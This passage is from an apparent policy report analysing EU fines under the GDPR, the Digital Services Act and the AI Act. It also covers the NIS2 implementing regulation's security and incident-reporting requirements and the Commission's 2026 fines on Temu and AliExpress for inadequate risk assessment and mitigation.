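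The ruling makes a large difference to small subsidiaries. Under the EDPB's method, the starting amount for a breach of Article 32 of medium seriousness would be between €80,000 and €400,000 for an independent company with a turnover of €60 million. If the company belonged to a group with a turnover of €10 billion, the range would be €20 million to €40 million. The authority would still have to check that the final fine was proportionate to the infringement. Clifford Chance's *Advocate General's opinion on administrative fines under the GDPR* (2024) welcomed the distinction that Leila Medina, the Court's adviser in the case, drew between the maximum fine and the actual fine.

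### Fines under the Digital Services Act

The same company with a turnover of €10 billion would face a maximum fine of €600 million under the Digital Services Act and €300 million under the AI Act. Its actual fine is much harder to estimate, because the Commission does not appear to have published a fining method for either law. It could publish one, since it has had public guidelines for competition fines for many years.

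Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity, duration and recurrence of the infringement when setting a fine, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*. The Act sets no bands of seriousness and has no equivalent of the GDPR's separate factor for a company's degree of responsibility. The procedural rules the Commission adopted for the Act in June 2023 cover matters such as inspections, companies' replies and access to the evidence, but not the amount of a fine.

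The Commission issued the first fine under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, fining the social network X €120 million. The fine was for misleading "verified" badges, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers, so the Commission did not have to judge whether X had mitigated systemic risks. SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* reports that the Commission considered the nature of the infringements, the number of EU users affected and the duration. Officials said they had not calculated the fine from X's total turnover, according to Eunews (2025). If the Commission keeps to that approach, other companies will not be able to predict their fines by scaling X's fine to their own size.

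The Commission did borrow from competition law to decide whom to fine. It addressed the decision to X's Irish company, two parent companies and Elon Musk personally, treating them as a single economic unit (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*). This goes further than *ILVA*, where the group's turnover only raised the limit on the subsidiary's fine.

### Fines under the AI Act

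The AI Act's provision on fines for model providers, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 101*, also requires intention or negligence. If judges apply the *Deutsche Wohnen* test, a provider will be at fault when it could not have been unaware that it was infringing the law. A provider could dispute fault more easily where nobody has yet defined adequate mitigation than where its own tests had revealed the danger.

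When the Commission sets the amount, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, as well as proportionality and appropriateness. It must also take into account commitments that the provider made to the Commission or in a code of practice. The wording is unclear on whether such commitments should lower a fine or whether breaking them should raise it. Under the GDPR, the EDPB treats compliance with an approved code as a possible mitigating factor and a relevant failure to follow one as a possible aggravating factor.

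The 3% maximum also applies to a provider that gives the Commission misleading information or refuses it access to a model, so an AI company cannot lower its maximum fine by withholding evidence of poor mitigation. Under the Digital Services Act, the maximum for misleading information is only 1%.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets detailed procedural rules for these cases but contains no method for setting the amount of a fine. The rules have applied since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A provider has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It receives the documents cited in those findings, with confidential details removed, but normally only its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the full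 file. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings.

The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts the period, up to a total of ten years. The period pauses while the EU courts review the Commission's decision. That pause should prevent what happened in Bulgaria, where the tax agency escaped its fine because the time limit expired during the litigation.

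In October 2026 the Commission published similar draft rules for AI systems that companies build on their own models or integrate into very large platforms. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that these too cover access to evidence, confidentiality and time limits. The consultation closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year.

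## NIS2: written security requirements and two levels of supervision

In the GDPR cases, regulators decided after a breach what adequate security required, and then worked out a fine. Under NIS2, the Commission has written detailed security requirements in advance for cloud companies and certain other digital businesses, and national authorities can check the most important organisations before anything goes wrong.

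### From ten subjects to a detailed annex

Article 21 of NIS2 lists ten subjects that every organisation's security measures must cover, but some entries are only a few words long. The one on incidents simply reads "incident handling". EU lawmakers therefore instructed the Commission to write technical requirements for a group of digital services that often operate across borders. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) entered into force on 7 November 2024, as Hunton's *Implementing Regulation Developing NIS2 Rules for Certain Digital Service Providers* reports. It covers:

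- cloud services, data centres and content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their users
- companies that manage other organisations' IT or security
- online marketplaces, search engines and social networks
- trust services, such as electronic signatures
- operators of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numerical addresses that computers use

Unlike the directive, the regulation applies without a national law to put it into effect. It does not cover hospitals, railways or electricity companies, which follow their own member state's law on the ten subjects. The Commission may, however, adopt similar requirements for them.

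The regulation's annex expands the ten subjects into 13 chapters and draws on standards such as ISO 27001. ENISA's non-binding *Technical Implementation Guidance* (Moulinos and Theocharidou, 2025), published in June 2025, gives advice on each requirement in the annex and examples of evidence that a company could show an authority.

### Access control

The directive requires "access control policies" and, where appropriate, multi-factor login. The annex sets out seven groups of requirements for access control. A company must give people only the access their work requires, change that access when they leave or change roles, and keep a register of the rights it has granted. Administrators need separate accounts for administrative work, with strong login procedures such as multi-factor login. For other users, the company must use multi-factor login or continuous identity checks where appropriate,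 depending on how sensitive the system is.

Moulinos and Theocharidou are more specific, advising companies to enforce multi-factor login on internet-facing systems such as email, remote desktops and virtual private networks. In their ranking, the strongest methods resist phishing because the user and the service share no secret that an attacker could steal. Approval prompts on a phone come next, and codes sent by text message or email are a last resort. They recommend passwords of at least 8 characters for accounts with multi-factor login and 14 for accounts without it. Companies should review access rights at least once a year and check every active identity at least once a quarter.

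ENISA's examples of evidence for multi-factor login include system settings, login records and a risk assessment that explains which systems need it. British Airways could not produce such a risk assessment for the applications it had exempted. A cloud company with the same gap today would have to explain why it had not followed ENISA's advice, and losing that explanation could itself breach the regulation.

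### Incident handling

The annex divides incident handling into six stages, from a written policy to a review after the event. One stage is monitoring, for which a company must use its risk assessment to decide which systems to log. The annex lists 12 kinds of information the logs should include where appropriate, such as logins, administrators' activity and changes to user accounts. The company must review the logs for unusual patterns and make sure someone qualified responds to an alarm "in a timely manner".

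The ENISA guidance suggests events that might set off an alarm, such as three or more account lockouts within 15 minutes, or two or more cases within 24 hours in which an ordinary user gains administrator's rights. Moulinos and Theocharidou add that the right thresholds depend on the company, since some are under constant attack. They also advise companies to test their response procedures at least once a year. As evidence, a company could show its alarm settings, records of past alarms and the results of drills.

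Capita might have met several of these requirements on paper, since it had a working alarm and a target response time, but it missed that target by more than two days. Neither the annex nor the guidance sets a number of hours for a timely response, so an authority would still have to judge what counts as timely, and the company's own target would be an obvious starting point.

### The duty to explain an omission

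Many requirements in the annex apply only "where appropriate", "where applicable" or "to the extent feasible". A company may conclude that such a requirement does not suit it, but under Article 2 of the regulation it must then document its reasoning in a comprehensible way. Company law has a similar arrangement called "comply or explain".

Suppose a cloud company leaves multi-factor login off a test server and explains that the server holds no customer data. An authority can check whether that is true, and whether an intruder could use the server to reach systems that do. The explanation does not bind the authority, but it gives inspectors a specific claim to test. Meta and the Irish regulator had argued about what kind of records Meta needed to keep under the GDPR's general accountability duty. The NIS2 implementing regulation settles that question for each requirement a company leaves out,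 because the company must write down its reasons.

It does not specify when the company must write the explanation, but one written after a breach would probably carry little weight.

Several other provisions allow exceptions on similar terms. A company may decline to install a security update if the disadvantages outweigh the benefits, but it must record and substantiate its reasons. A very small company that cannot divide conflicting duties between different people may use another safeguard, such as closer supervision by management. When a company chooses how to reduce a risk, it must consider the cost in relation to the expected benefit. This requirement fits the balancing view of cost better than the EDPB's stricter one. Someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk must then do so.

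Some requirements have no such qualification, including the duties to keep a register of access rights and to change a departing employee's access. A company can still rely on the regulation's general instruction to take account of its size and exposure to risk, but that probably affects how it meets these requirements more than whether it has to.

The guidance is looser still. Moulinos and Theocharidou accept that companies may use other methods and other evidence, and they consider it "a very strict approach to supervision" for an authority to demand everything they list. National authorities decide how much to ask for. As with the AI Act's Code of Practice, a company that follows all the guidance has a good argument that it complied, but has not proved it.

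### Fixed thresholds for reporting incidents

The Commission was much more precise about when an incident is "significant", which means that the company must report it. Any company under the regulation must report an incident that causes, or could cause, one of the following:

- a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower
- the theft of trade secrets
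- a death or considerable damage to someone's health

A company must also report a successful and apparently malicious intrusion that could severely disrupt its operations. The financial threshold is the lower of €500,000 and 5% of turnover, so the 5% figure matters only to companies with a turnover below €10 million. Smaller incidents with the same apparent cause count as one significant incident if they occur at least twice in six months and together exceed the financial threshold.

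The regulation adds thresholds for each type of service. The table gives those for interruptions. Planned maintenance does not count.

| Service | Complete outage | Reduced service |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud, content delivery, managed IT and managed security | More than 30 minutes | More than 1 hour for over 5% of EU users or over 1 million, whichever is smaller |
| Data centres | Any length | More than 1 hour |
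| Domain name services | More than 30 minutes | Average response slower than 10 seconds for more than 1 hour |
| Registries for top-level domains such as .fr | Any length | Average response slower than 10 seconds for more than 1 hour |
| Online marketplaces, search engines and social networks | Any length, if it affects over 5% of EU users or over 1 million, whichever is smaller | The same |
| Trust services | More than 20 minutes, or more than 1 hour in a calendar week | Over 1% of EU users or over 200,000, whichever is smaller |

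Compromised data can also make an incident significant. A cloud company or social network must report any suspected attack that compromises data connected with its service, however few people it affects. If the cause was accidental, such as a software error, the threshold is again 5% of EU users or 1 million users.

The Commission relaxed several of these rules after consulting industry. In the draft, the financial threshold was €100,000 and a cloud outage became significant after ten minutes, according to comments by the Federation of German Industries, BDI (2024). The federation wanted a threshold of €1 million, as under the previous directive, and pointed out that ten minutes without business software at a weekend might harm nobody. It also objected that a test based on damage to the company's reputation was too subjective, and the Commission dropped that test. The Commission kept the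 rule that meeting a single criterion is enough, although the technology industry group ECIS (2024) had asked for at least two.

Companies also worried about the 24-hour deadline for an early warning. BDI argued that a company could rarely calculate its losses within a day of an attack. The final regulation lets companies estimate losses, and the 24 hours start only when a company has made an initial assessment and is reasonably certain that a significant incident has occurred.

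These thresholds are easier to apply than the security requirements because a company can measure the length of an outage or count the users affected. The consequences of reporting are harder to predict. Under the directive, reporting does not in itself increase an organisation's liability, but a significant incident can justify a special audit of an essential entity, and the auditors may find weaknesses that increase its liability.

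### Certainty, paperwork and rules that age

Industry groups wanted common requirements across the EU but disliked the amount of detail. BDI welcomed harmonisation because it would reduce costs for companies that operate in several countries, but it asked the Commission to replace the detailed requirements with references to standards such as ISO 27001. DIGITALEUROPE's *Optimising NIS2 risk management and reporting compliance* (2024) warned that the Commission would have to amend the annex whenever the state of the art changed. It proposed treating the annex as guidelines and accepting any alternative that gave the same protection. Inside Privacy's *NIS2 Commission Publishes Long-Awaited Draft Implementing Regulation* predicted that the level of detail would surprise many companies.

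The Commission kept the annex binding but softened parts of it. The draft required companies to log all incoming and outgoing traffic, which DIGITALEUROPE called costly and inefficient. The final version requires them to log only relevant traffic, and only where appropriate. The Commission also dropped a requirement to store logs centrally, a practice DIGITALEUROPE considered a security risk in itself. Companies now have to identify the root cause of an incident only "where possible".

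The Commission conceded less on other points. Companies must still have a process for obtaining information about the hardware and software components in the critical technology they buy, although ECIS had argued that this would spread sensitive information among many customers without improving security. The Commission also ignored a request for a one-year grace period, but authorities may take into account how long companies need to make the changes.

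Most of the annex names no product or technical version, so the concern that it will become outdated is only partly justified. For example, it requires companies to use state-of-the-art login methods as far as feasible and to keep their cryptography under review as the state of the art changes. The more specific figures are in ENISA's guidance, which the agency can revise without new legislation. The accompanying table, which matches the requirements to international standards and national frameworks, is already at version 1.2 (ENISA, 2025).

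Passwords are an exception. The annex requires companies to make users change their login credentials at set intervals, without adding "where appropriate". Many security specialists now advise against routine password changes because people tend to respond with predictable variations, such as adding a number to the old password. Moulinos and Theocharidou recommend changes "as necessary", for instance after a security incident. A company that follows this guidance and sets no interval could breach the annex. The annex does not specify how long the interval must be, so the company can reduce the problem by choosing a very long one. Even so, the rule was arguably out of date when the Commission adopted it.

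Security specialists have also asked what the evidence proves. In its *Feedback Form ENISA Technical Guidance NIS2* (2025), the European Cyber Security Organisation wanted ENISA to include maturity models, which grade how well developed a company's security practices are. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, found that the draft guidance addressed several of its concerns but left critical problems in the annex unresolved.

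Much of the evidence ENISA suggests consists of policies, schedules and review records, which a company can produce without being secure. But the list also includes log samples, system settings and interviews with staff, which reveal more about what happens in practice. The annex itself requires companies to test their security and assess whether their measures work. Companies are therefore likely to get away with complying only on paper mainly if authorities accept the documents that are easiest to collect.

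Smaller companies have a stronger complaint. RIPE NCC, which distributes internet addresses in Europe and neighbouring regions, asked for requirements that increase gradually with an organisation's size and risk. The European Data Centre Association (EUDCA), in *Draft implementing regulation on cybersecurity risk-management measures and significant incident reporting*, warned of extra administrative work and said operators who house customers' machines might have to break confidentiality agreements. Kerr-Shaw, Werry and colleagues (2025), in *NIS2 Update*, expect ENISA's standards to require significant investment from many newly regulated organisations.

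On balance, the detail seems worth having for this group of companies. The ICO and the CNIL repeatedly found the same basic failings, such as weak remote login and poor monitoring, and the annex now gives companies advance notice that they must deal with both. It helps less with a new kind of attack for which nobody has established a good defence.

### Essential and important entities compared

NIS2 requires member states to give their authorities a minimum set of supervisory powers, which are wider for essential entities than for important ones. A large cloud company is normally an essential entity, while an online marketplace, search engine or social network is normally only an important one, whatever its size.

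| | Essential entities | Important entities |
|---|---|---|
| When authorities may check | At any time | After evidence, an indication or information that suggests non-compliance |
| Inspections | On site or remote, including random checks | On site or remote |
| Audits | Regular, targeted and ad hoc | Targeted |
| Security scans and demands for documents | Yes | Yes |
| Warnings, binding instructions and orders | Yes | Yes |
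| Officer to monitor compliance for a set period | Yes | Not required |
| Suspension of a certificate or authorisation | Yes, after a missed deadline | Not required |
| Temporary ban on a chief executive | Yes, after a missed deadline | Not required |
| Maximum fine under national law | At least €10 million or 2% of group turnover, whichever is higher | At least €7 million or 1.4% of group turnover, whichever is higher |

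The power to check at any time could change the kind of case that authorities bring. The British, Irish and French cases all began after something had gone wrong, and British Airways complained that the ICO was judging it with hindsight. An inspector who found the same missing login check before an attack would not be judging with hindsight, but the authority would have to explain why the measure was inadequate without pointing to stolen data.

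It is uncertain how often this will happen, because the directive sets no minimum number of inspections and lets authorities concentrate on the organisations that pose the greatest risk. Audits by an independent body cost the authority little, because the organisation normally pays for them. For important entities, authorities have to wait for a sign of non-compliance, but a customer's complaint or a news report could be enough.

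An authority that finds a weakness can order the organisation to correct it in a particular way by a particular date, without fining it first. The order makes a general duty specific, so the authority can show fairly easily whether the organisation obeyed. If an essential entity ignores the order and then misses a final deadline, the authority can seek a suspension or a ban on the chief executive. Both measures end once the organisation complies, and neither applies to public administration.

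The directive also lists conduct that authorities must always treat as serious, including repeated violations, failure to report or remedy a significant incident, failure to obey binding instructions, obstruction of an audit and false information about security measures. Having inadequate measures does not automatically count as serious. As in the Irish cases against Meta, authorities may therefore find it easier to punish an organisation for how it dealt with a problem or with them than for inadequate security.

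When setting fines, authorities must consider factors similar to those in the GDPR, but the directive sets no starting amounts like the EDPB's. National authorities could therefore impose quite different fines for similar failings.

### What managers are responsible for

NIS2 makes cybersecurity a personal responsibility of senior managers in both essential and important entities. The management body must approve the security measures and oversee how staff carry them out, and its members must take training. Member states must ensure that managers can be held liable, but the directive leaves most of the details to national law.

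The annex strengthens this duty for digital companies. Their management bodies must approve the main security policy and review it at least once a year. They, or other managers with the necessary authority, must also accept the results of risk assessments and any remaining risks. If a company accepts a known weakness, there should be a record of who agreed to it. That record would make it harder for a chief executive to claim that the decision was the IT department's, but it could also protect a manager who had made a reasonable choice.

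Many managers were not ready for this role. *On NIS2 Post Implementation* (Sciacovelli, Skropke and colleagues, 2025) summarises an ENISA survey of about 1,350 companies. Leaders took part in dedicated cybersecurity training at only 51% of them. Between 80% and 90% of companies expected to need more cybersecurity staff to meet NIS2 and related laws.

### Late national laws and the first years of enforcement

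Member states had until 17 October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, and most missed the deadline. Sciacovelli and colleagues, writing for an outside group that advises ENISA, reported that only about eight states, including Belgium and Italy, had done so by June 2025. About 19 others were well advanced, and the group expected them to finish before the end of that year. Ireland was among the late states, and its National Cyber Security Centre wrote the *NIS2 Draft Risk Management Measures Guidance* while the necessary bill was still pending.

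The national laws and drafts also differ in content. Hungary introduced its own risk classes, Germany kept a stricter layer of duties for particularly critical services, and Austria required a longer list of measures than Article 21. Belgium created CyberFundamentals, a framework similar but not identical to ISO 27001. Sciacovelli and colleagues describe a company whose compliance at home does not satisfy a customer in another member state. They want ENISA to develop a single EU-wide baseline, possibly from its June 2025 guidance, so they see common written requirements as a way to reduce the burden on companies.

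Digital companies under the implementing regulation avoid much of this variation, because its annex is the same in every member state. But the powers to inspect them, give them orders and fine them come from each state's legislation. In a state that was late to transpose NIS2, a cloud company could have had detailed duties from November 2024 before any authority had the full NIS2 powers to enforce them.

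The Commission has twice proposed amending the directive. The first proposal was part of a broader package on digital law in November 2025, and Osborne Clarke's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) marks its amendments in the text. The second followed in January 2026, together with a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act, which governs ENISA and security certification. The second package was still under debate in May 2026, when DIGITALEUROPE's *Fixing certification supply chains and critical entities* (2026) called for clearer criteria for classifying suppliers as high-risk and for measures that apply only where existing EU rules cannot deal with the risk.

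It is unclear whether any national authority has fined an organisation under NIS2 for inadequate security measures. Many such decisions are unlikely, because an authority whose powers began at the end of 2025 would have had less than a year to use them by early December 2026. By comparison, the CNIL fined Free about 15 months after the intrusion, and the ICO took two and a half years to fine Capita. Authorities in Belgium and Italy started earlier, but an inspector who found a weakness there could have ordered the organisation to correct it without imposing a fine.

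## Temu and AliExpress: the first fines for inadequate risk assessment and mitigation

NIS2 authorities have had little time to bring cases, but the Commission has already fined two Chinese-owned online marketplaces for breaching the Digital Services Act's duties on systemic risk. On 28 May 2026 it fined Temu €200 million for failing to properly assess the risk of illegal products on its platform, as Article 34 requires. On 20 July it fined AliExpress, part of the Alibaba group, €550 million for failing to assess that risk and failing to mitigate it, a duty under Article 35. The only earlier fine under the Act, on X in December 2025, concerned transparency and deceptive design, as Pingen explains in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (2026).

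| | Temu | AliExpress |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proceedings opened | 31 October 2024 | 14 March 2024 |
| Preliminary findings | 28 July 2025 | 18 June 2025 |
| Decision | 28 May 2026 | 20 July 2026 |
| Time from opening to fine | 19 months | 28 months |
| Breach | Risk assessment | Risk assessment and mitigation |
| Fine | €200 million | €550 million |
| Users in the EU | 130 million | 193 million |

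The user figures come from *AliExpress hit with record EU fine* (Oelofse, 2026). The Commission does not appear to have published the full text of either decision. Its press releases describe the failings but leave out most of the numbers behind them, so outsiders cannot yet check how the Commission weighed the evidence.

### What Temu left out of its risk assessment

The case followed a complaint in May 2024 from BEUC, the European consumer organisation. According to BEUC's *Commission's findings on Temu is a first step*, the complaint was about sellers that buyers could not trace, manipulative design and a lack of transparency about how Temu recommended products. The Commission sent Temu requests for information in June and October 2024 and then opened formal proceedings. It eventually fined Temu over the company's own risk assessment, which the Act requires every very large platform to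 carry out at least once a year.

The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists three failings in Temu's 2024 risk assessment. Temu relied on general information about online retail risks instead of evidence about its own marketplace, such as public reports and product tests. It seriously underestimated how often EU shoppers were likely to come across illegal goods. It also did not properly assess how its design could spread those goods further through recommender systems, which choose the products each shopper sees, and programmes in which influencers promote products.

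An official could detect the first failing by reading the report. To establish the second, the Commission needed to know how common illegal goods were on Temu. It hired an independent testing organisation to carry out a mystery shopping exercise, buying products as ordinary customers would. A "very high percentage" of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests. A high percentage of the baby toys posed a medium to high risk, because they contained too much of certain chemicals or had detachable parts that could suffocate a child. Data from customs and market surveillance authorities also showed high rates of non-compliance in the categories they had tested.

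The strength of this evidence is hard to judge without the percentages or sample sizes. The testers looked at chargers and baby toys, which are dangerous when badly made, so their results do not show what share of all products on Temu is illegal. But the Commission only had to show that Temu's estimate was much too low, and several independent sources supported that conclusion. Temu could also have bought and tested the same products itself, so it would struggle to argue that it could not have obtained the information.

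Unlike the data security decisions, the Commission's announcement mentions no particular incident. The Commission fined the company €200 million for misjudging a risk, whether or not anyone had been hurt.

### How AliExpress's controls failed

The AliExpress decision is broader. CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain, published a full translation of the Commission's announcement, which separates the findings on risk assessment from those on risk mitigation.

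In its assessment, AliExpress did not properly examine whether it had enough staff to review suspicious products. It overestimated how well its detection system worked and did not realistically account for the gap between the number of human moderators and their workload. It also failed to assess how its recommendations and advertising made the problem worse. In the Commission's tests, AliExpress recommended or advertised many illegal products to shoppers before removing them.

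AliExpress also relied on a single quantitative measure of its moderation, which did not adequately show whether the system stopped illegal products from appearing, or from reappearing in a similar form. The announcement does not name the measure, but a single number can mislead. Suppose a marketplace has 100,000 illegal listings, users report 1,000 of them, and moderators remove 990. The company can truthfully claim that it removes 99% of reported listings, while 99,010 illegal listings remain on sale. If the sellers then post the removed products again with new photographs, this rate doesn't change. The Commission compared AliExpress's measure with its own evidence, which showed that large numbers of illegal products kept circulating despite the moderation.

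On mitigation, the Commission found four shortcomings:

- **Detection.** Counterfeits, unsafe toys and hazardous cosmetics circulated widely, and some stayed online for several weeks after AliExpress had detected them.
- **Penalties.** AliExpress did not properly apply its own penalty policy, and shops that it had penalised for selling illegal products could stay active.
- **Product checks.** Sellers could avoid strict requirements by listing a product in the wrong category. AliExpress had too few staff to verify categories, and its checks did not catch the errors before publication.
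- **Counterfeits.** Sellers needed authorisation to list branded goods, but the system was understaffed and they easily got around it.

AliExpress already had all of these controls in some form, so the Commission could concentrate on how well they worked instead of drawing up its own list of safeguards for marketplaces. The ICO had similarly faulted British Airways for not following its own policy on multi-factor login. A penalty policy is particularly useful evidence because the company has already decided which sellers deserve a penalty, and an investigator can check whether they received it.

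It is less clear how effective a control has to be. On a marketplace with millions of listings, some illegal products will get past any system, and determined sellers adapt to its checks. The Commission linked the problem to specific causes, such as a shortage of staff or a check that sellers could evade, and did not treat the presence of illegal products as enough to prove a breach. The Court of Justice took a similar approach to data breaches in the Bulgarian tax agency case. But the Commission's announcement gives no acceptable rate of illegal listings, time limit for removing them or ratio of moderators to products. Other marketplaces can therefore learn from the decision which weaknesses to look for, but they cannot tell from it whether they have done enough.

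When the European Commission fined AliExpress, Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said, "Scale is not an excuse" (*Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta had pointed to scale in Ireland when it called bugs an inherent risk in such a large codebase. A company that profits from adding listings can reasonably be expected to add moderators too, though it may have a better defence if it can show that more moderators would have made little difference.

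### Why commitments did not prevent a fine

AliExpress had settled much of the same investigation a year before the fine. On 18 June 2025, the Commission accepted commitments from the company, made them legally binding, and sent it preliminary findings on the parts of the case that the commitments did not settle.

According to the Commission's text in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act*, AliExpress promised to improve its system for reporting illegal products, its complaint handling, the transparency of its advertising and recommendations, its tracing of sellers, and researchers' access to public data. It also promised to improve its monitoring and detection of certain illegal products, such as medicines and food supplements, including those that sellers promote through hidden links. AliExpress reports regularly to an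 independent monitoring trustee, which reports to the Commission every year. If AliExpress breaks a commitment, it automatically breaches the Act and the Commission can fine it.

The commitments left open whether AliExpress had properly assessed and mitigated the overall risk of illegal products. They overlap with that question, since detecting illegal medicines also helps mitigate the risk, but a company can fix one known route for illegal goods and still have too few moderators for everything else. According to IP Helpdesk's *EU fines AliExpress EUR550 million over illegal product risks* (2026), the commitments closed part of the investigation while the Commission continued with the broader question.

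The timing also helps to explain how the fine and the commitments could both stand. The fine covers conduct until at least June 2025, when the commitments had only just become binding, so it mainly punishes AliExpress for what it did before then.

*EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission found the commitments lacked specific, measurable targets and external verification. The criticism about verification is hard to reconcile with the appointment of an independent trustee. The criticism about targets is easier to understand, because a company can promise to run a better detection system without committing to catch any particular share of illegal products.

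Commitments end a case only on the points they cover. AliExpress accepted binding duties and outside monitoring but still received the largest fine under the Act so far. A company in its position might now offer commitments only if they settle the whole case, which could make partial settlements less common.

### Failure to assess is easier to prove than failure to mitigate

The same fact can support both breaches. AliExpress failed to assess risk properly because it did not consider its shortage of moderators realistically, and it failed to mitigate risk because the shortage left products unchecked. If it had described the shortage accurately but done nothing about it, it would have breached only the mitigation duty. A company could also, at least in theory, breach only the assessment duty by having good controls but a poor assessment.

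| | Failure to assess | Failure to mitigate |
|---|---|---|
| Legal standard | Diligent identification, analysis and assessment of the risk | Reasonable, proportionate and effective measures |
| Main evidence | The company's report, compared with facts it could have found | How the controls worked in practice and what got past them |
| Likely defence | The report was reasonable given what the company knew | Better controls would cost too much, block lawful sales or make little difference |
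| What the company must correct | Its analysis of the risk | The way it runs its service |

An assessment failure is usually easier to prove than a mitigation failure. The company has to give the Commission its report, whose text is fixed. If the report discusses online retail in general and contains no tests of the company's own products, the company cannot easily argue about what it meant. To prove a mitigation failure, the Commission has to understand how the company's controls operate, show that they do not work well enough, and answer the objection that a better measure would be disproportionate. The controls may also change during the investigation.

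The Temu case supports this view. The preliminary findings of July 2025 dealt only with risk assessment (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2025). The Commission did not issue preliminary findings on Temu's mitigation until 17 November 2026, almost 16 months later and nearly six months after the fine. Its provisional view is that Temu's product checks and penalty system are ineffective and its content moderation is weak (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*).

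The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026) shows how much detail these findings required. Temu asks sellers for test reports on a very small share of products and often does not check the reports it receives. It classifies toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk but does not prioritise them for physical inspection. It has often failed to follow up on spot checks, and has not increased inspections or moderators in line with the number of listings. A seller who has one shop closed can keep selling through others, and a trader can commit many serious infringements before Temu suspends any of their shops. Temu may still reply, and the Commission could change its mind.

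The Commission reached preliminary findings on both risk assessment and mitigation within 15 months of opening the AliExpress case, so investigating mitigation does not have to take longer than investigating risk assessment. AliExpress may have been easier to investigate because it had a written penalty policy that it did not apply. The Commission has not explained why it split the Temu case.

The Commission could fine Temu without first deciding whether the company's controls were good enough, as the Irish regulator could when it fined Meta for poor records. The Commission still called the failure to carry out a proper risk assessment "a particularly serious infringement" and described such assessments as a cornerstone of the Act.

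Risk assessments matter in practice because mitigation depends on them. A company that reports a small risk can argue that small measures are enough, but that argument is much weaker once the Commission has established that the company underestimated the risk. However, a fine for poor assessment does not in itself remove dangerous chargers from sale. Temu could write an excellent report about its illegal products and continue to sell them until the mitigation case ends.

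### The companies' replies and appeals

Both companies called their fines disproportionate and complained that the Commission had ignored improvements. Temu said the decision concerned its first assessment under the Act, from 2024, and "does not reflect the current state of our systems", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission imposes 200m penalty on Temu under DSA*. AliExpress told Jahangir's publication, Tech Policy Press, that the Commission had ignored its "sound risk management framework" and its "significant, proactive enhancements" when imposing the fine. Oelofse reports that AliExpress also said it had worked with the Commission to meet the regulator's "evolving expectations".

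Later improvements cannot undo an earlier breach, though a company's later conduct may justify a smaller fine, as it did for British Airways. The Commission gave AliExpress some credit because the Act is new, but its announcement mentions none for the company's improvements. Temu's complaint that the evidence was outdated is only partly right, because the Commission used an interim assessment from 2025 as well as the one from 2024. The preliminary findings on mitigation suggest that the improvements Temu described in May did not persuade the Commission.

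The point about evolving expectations is stronger. AliExpress wrote its first assessments in 2023 and 2024, before the Commission had decided any case on what an adequate assessment should contain. The Commission took this difficulty into account by reducing the fine because the law was new, but it has not published the size of the reduction. Later companies should expect less leniency, and Jahangir notes that future fines could be higher.

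The fines are small relative to the companies' size. The Next Web's *Brussels fines Temu €200M under the DSA for unsafe baby toys* puts Temu's at about 0.4% of its group's revenue. AliExpress's was about 0.45% of Alibaba's 2025 revenue, which Startmag's *Why the EU is punishing the Chinese AliExpress with a huge fine* gives as €122 billion. The maximum is 6%. The companies' better argument is probably that the fines are too high for the particular breaches, and the Commission's position on this is harder to assess because it has not published its calculation. AliExpress has about one and a half times as many EU users as Temu, but its fine was 2.75 times as large. AliExpress had also failed to mitigate risks adequately, but the Commission has not disclosed how much of the fine was for that breach.

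Temu's parent company, PDD Holdings, and its affiliate Whaleco Technology have appealed the fine, as Tar and Crofts reported on 17 August in *Temu companies appealing €200m EU fine* (2026). The appeal may lead EU judges to decide how specific a risk assessment must be and how far the Commission may rely on tests of selected products.

Reports differ on whether AliExpress planned to appeal. Oelofse wrote that it did, but *'It is a failure by AliExpress'* (Corder, 2026) quotes the company as saying only that it was "considering all available options". It is unclear whether it has gone to court. Companies normally have a little over two months from notification to challenge a Commission decision, so any appeal should have reached the General Court by about early October.

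### Action plans after the fines

A company that the Commission has fined under the Act must also submit an action plan explaining how it will put things right. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, has a month to give its opinion on the plan. The Commission then has another month to decide whether to accept the plan and to set a deadline for carrying it out. If the company does not comply, the Commission can impose periodic penalty payments, which increase for as long as the delay continues.

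Temu's plan was due on 28 August 2026, and the Commission accepted it on 26 October. An appeal to the EU courts does not automatically suspend a decision, so Temu had to prepare the plan while contesting the finding behind it. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) describes five measures. Temu will:

- analyse the risks of its own platform
- use "reliable metrics" to measure whether its safeguards reduce the spread of illegal content
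- assess the limits of its content moderation
- examine whether its recommender systems spread illegal goods
- study how sellers manipulate its features to promote them

These measures closely match the failings in the decision, but they also address poor metrics, which the Commission had not listed among Temu's failings in May. It criticised AliExpress for poor metrics in July and had accepted Temu's plan by October. The public description does not specify what makes a metric reliable. Judging by the AliExpress case, it should at least capture unreported illegal products and products that return after removal. Regular test purchases would be one way to obtain such figures, since the Commission used them to check Temu's own estimate.

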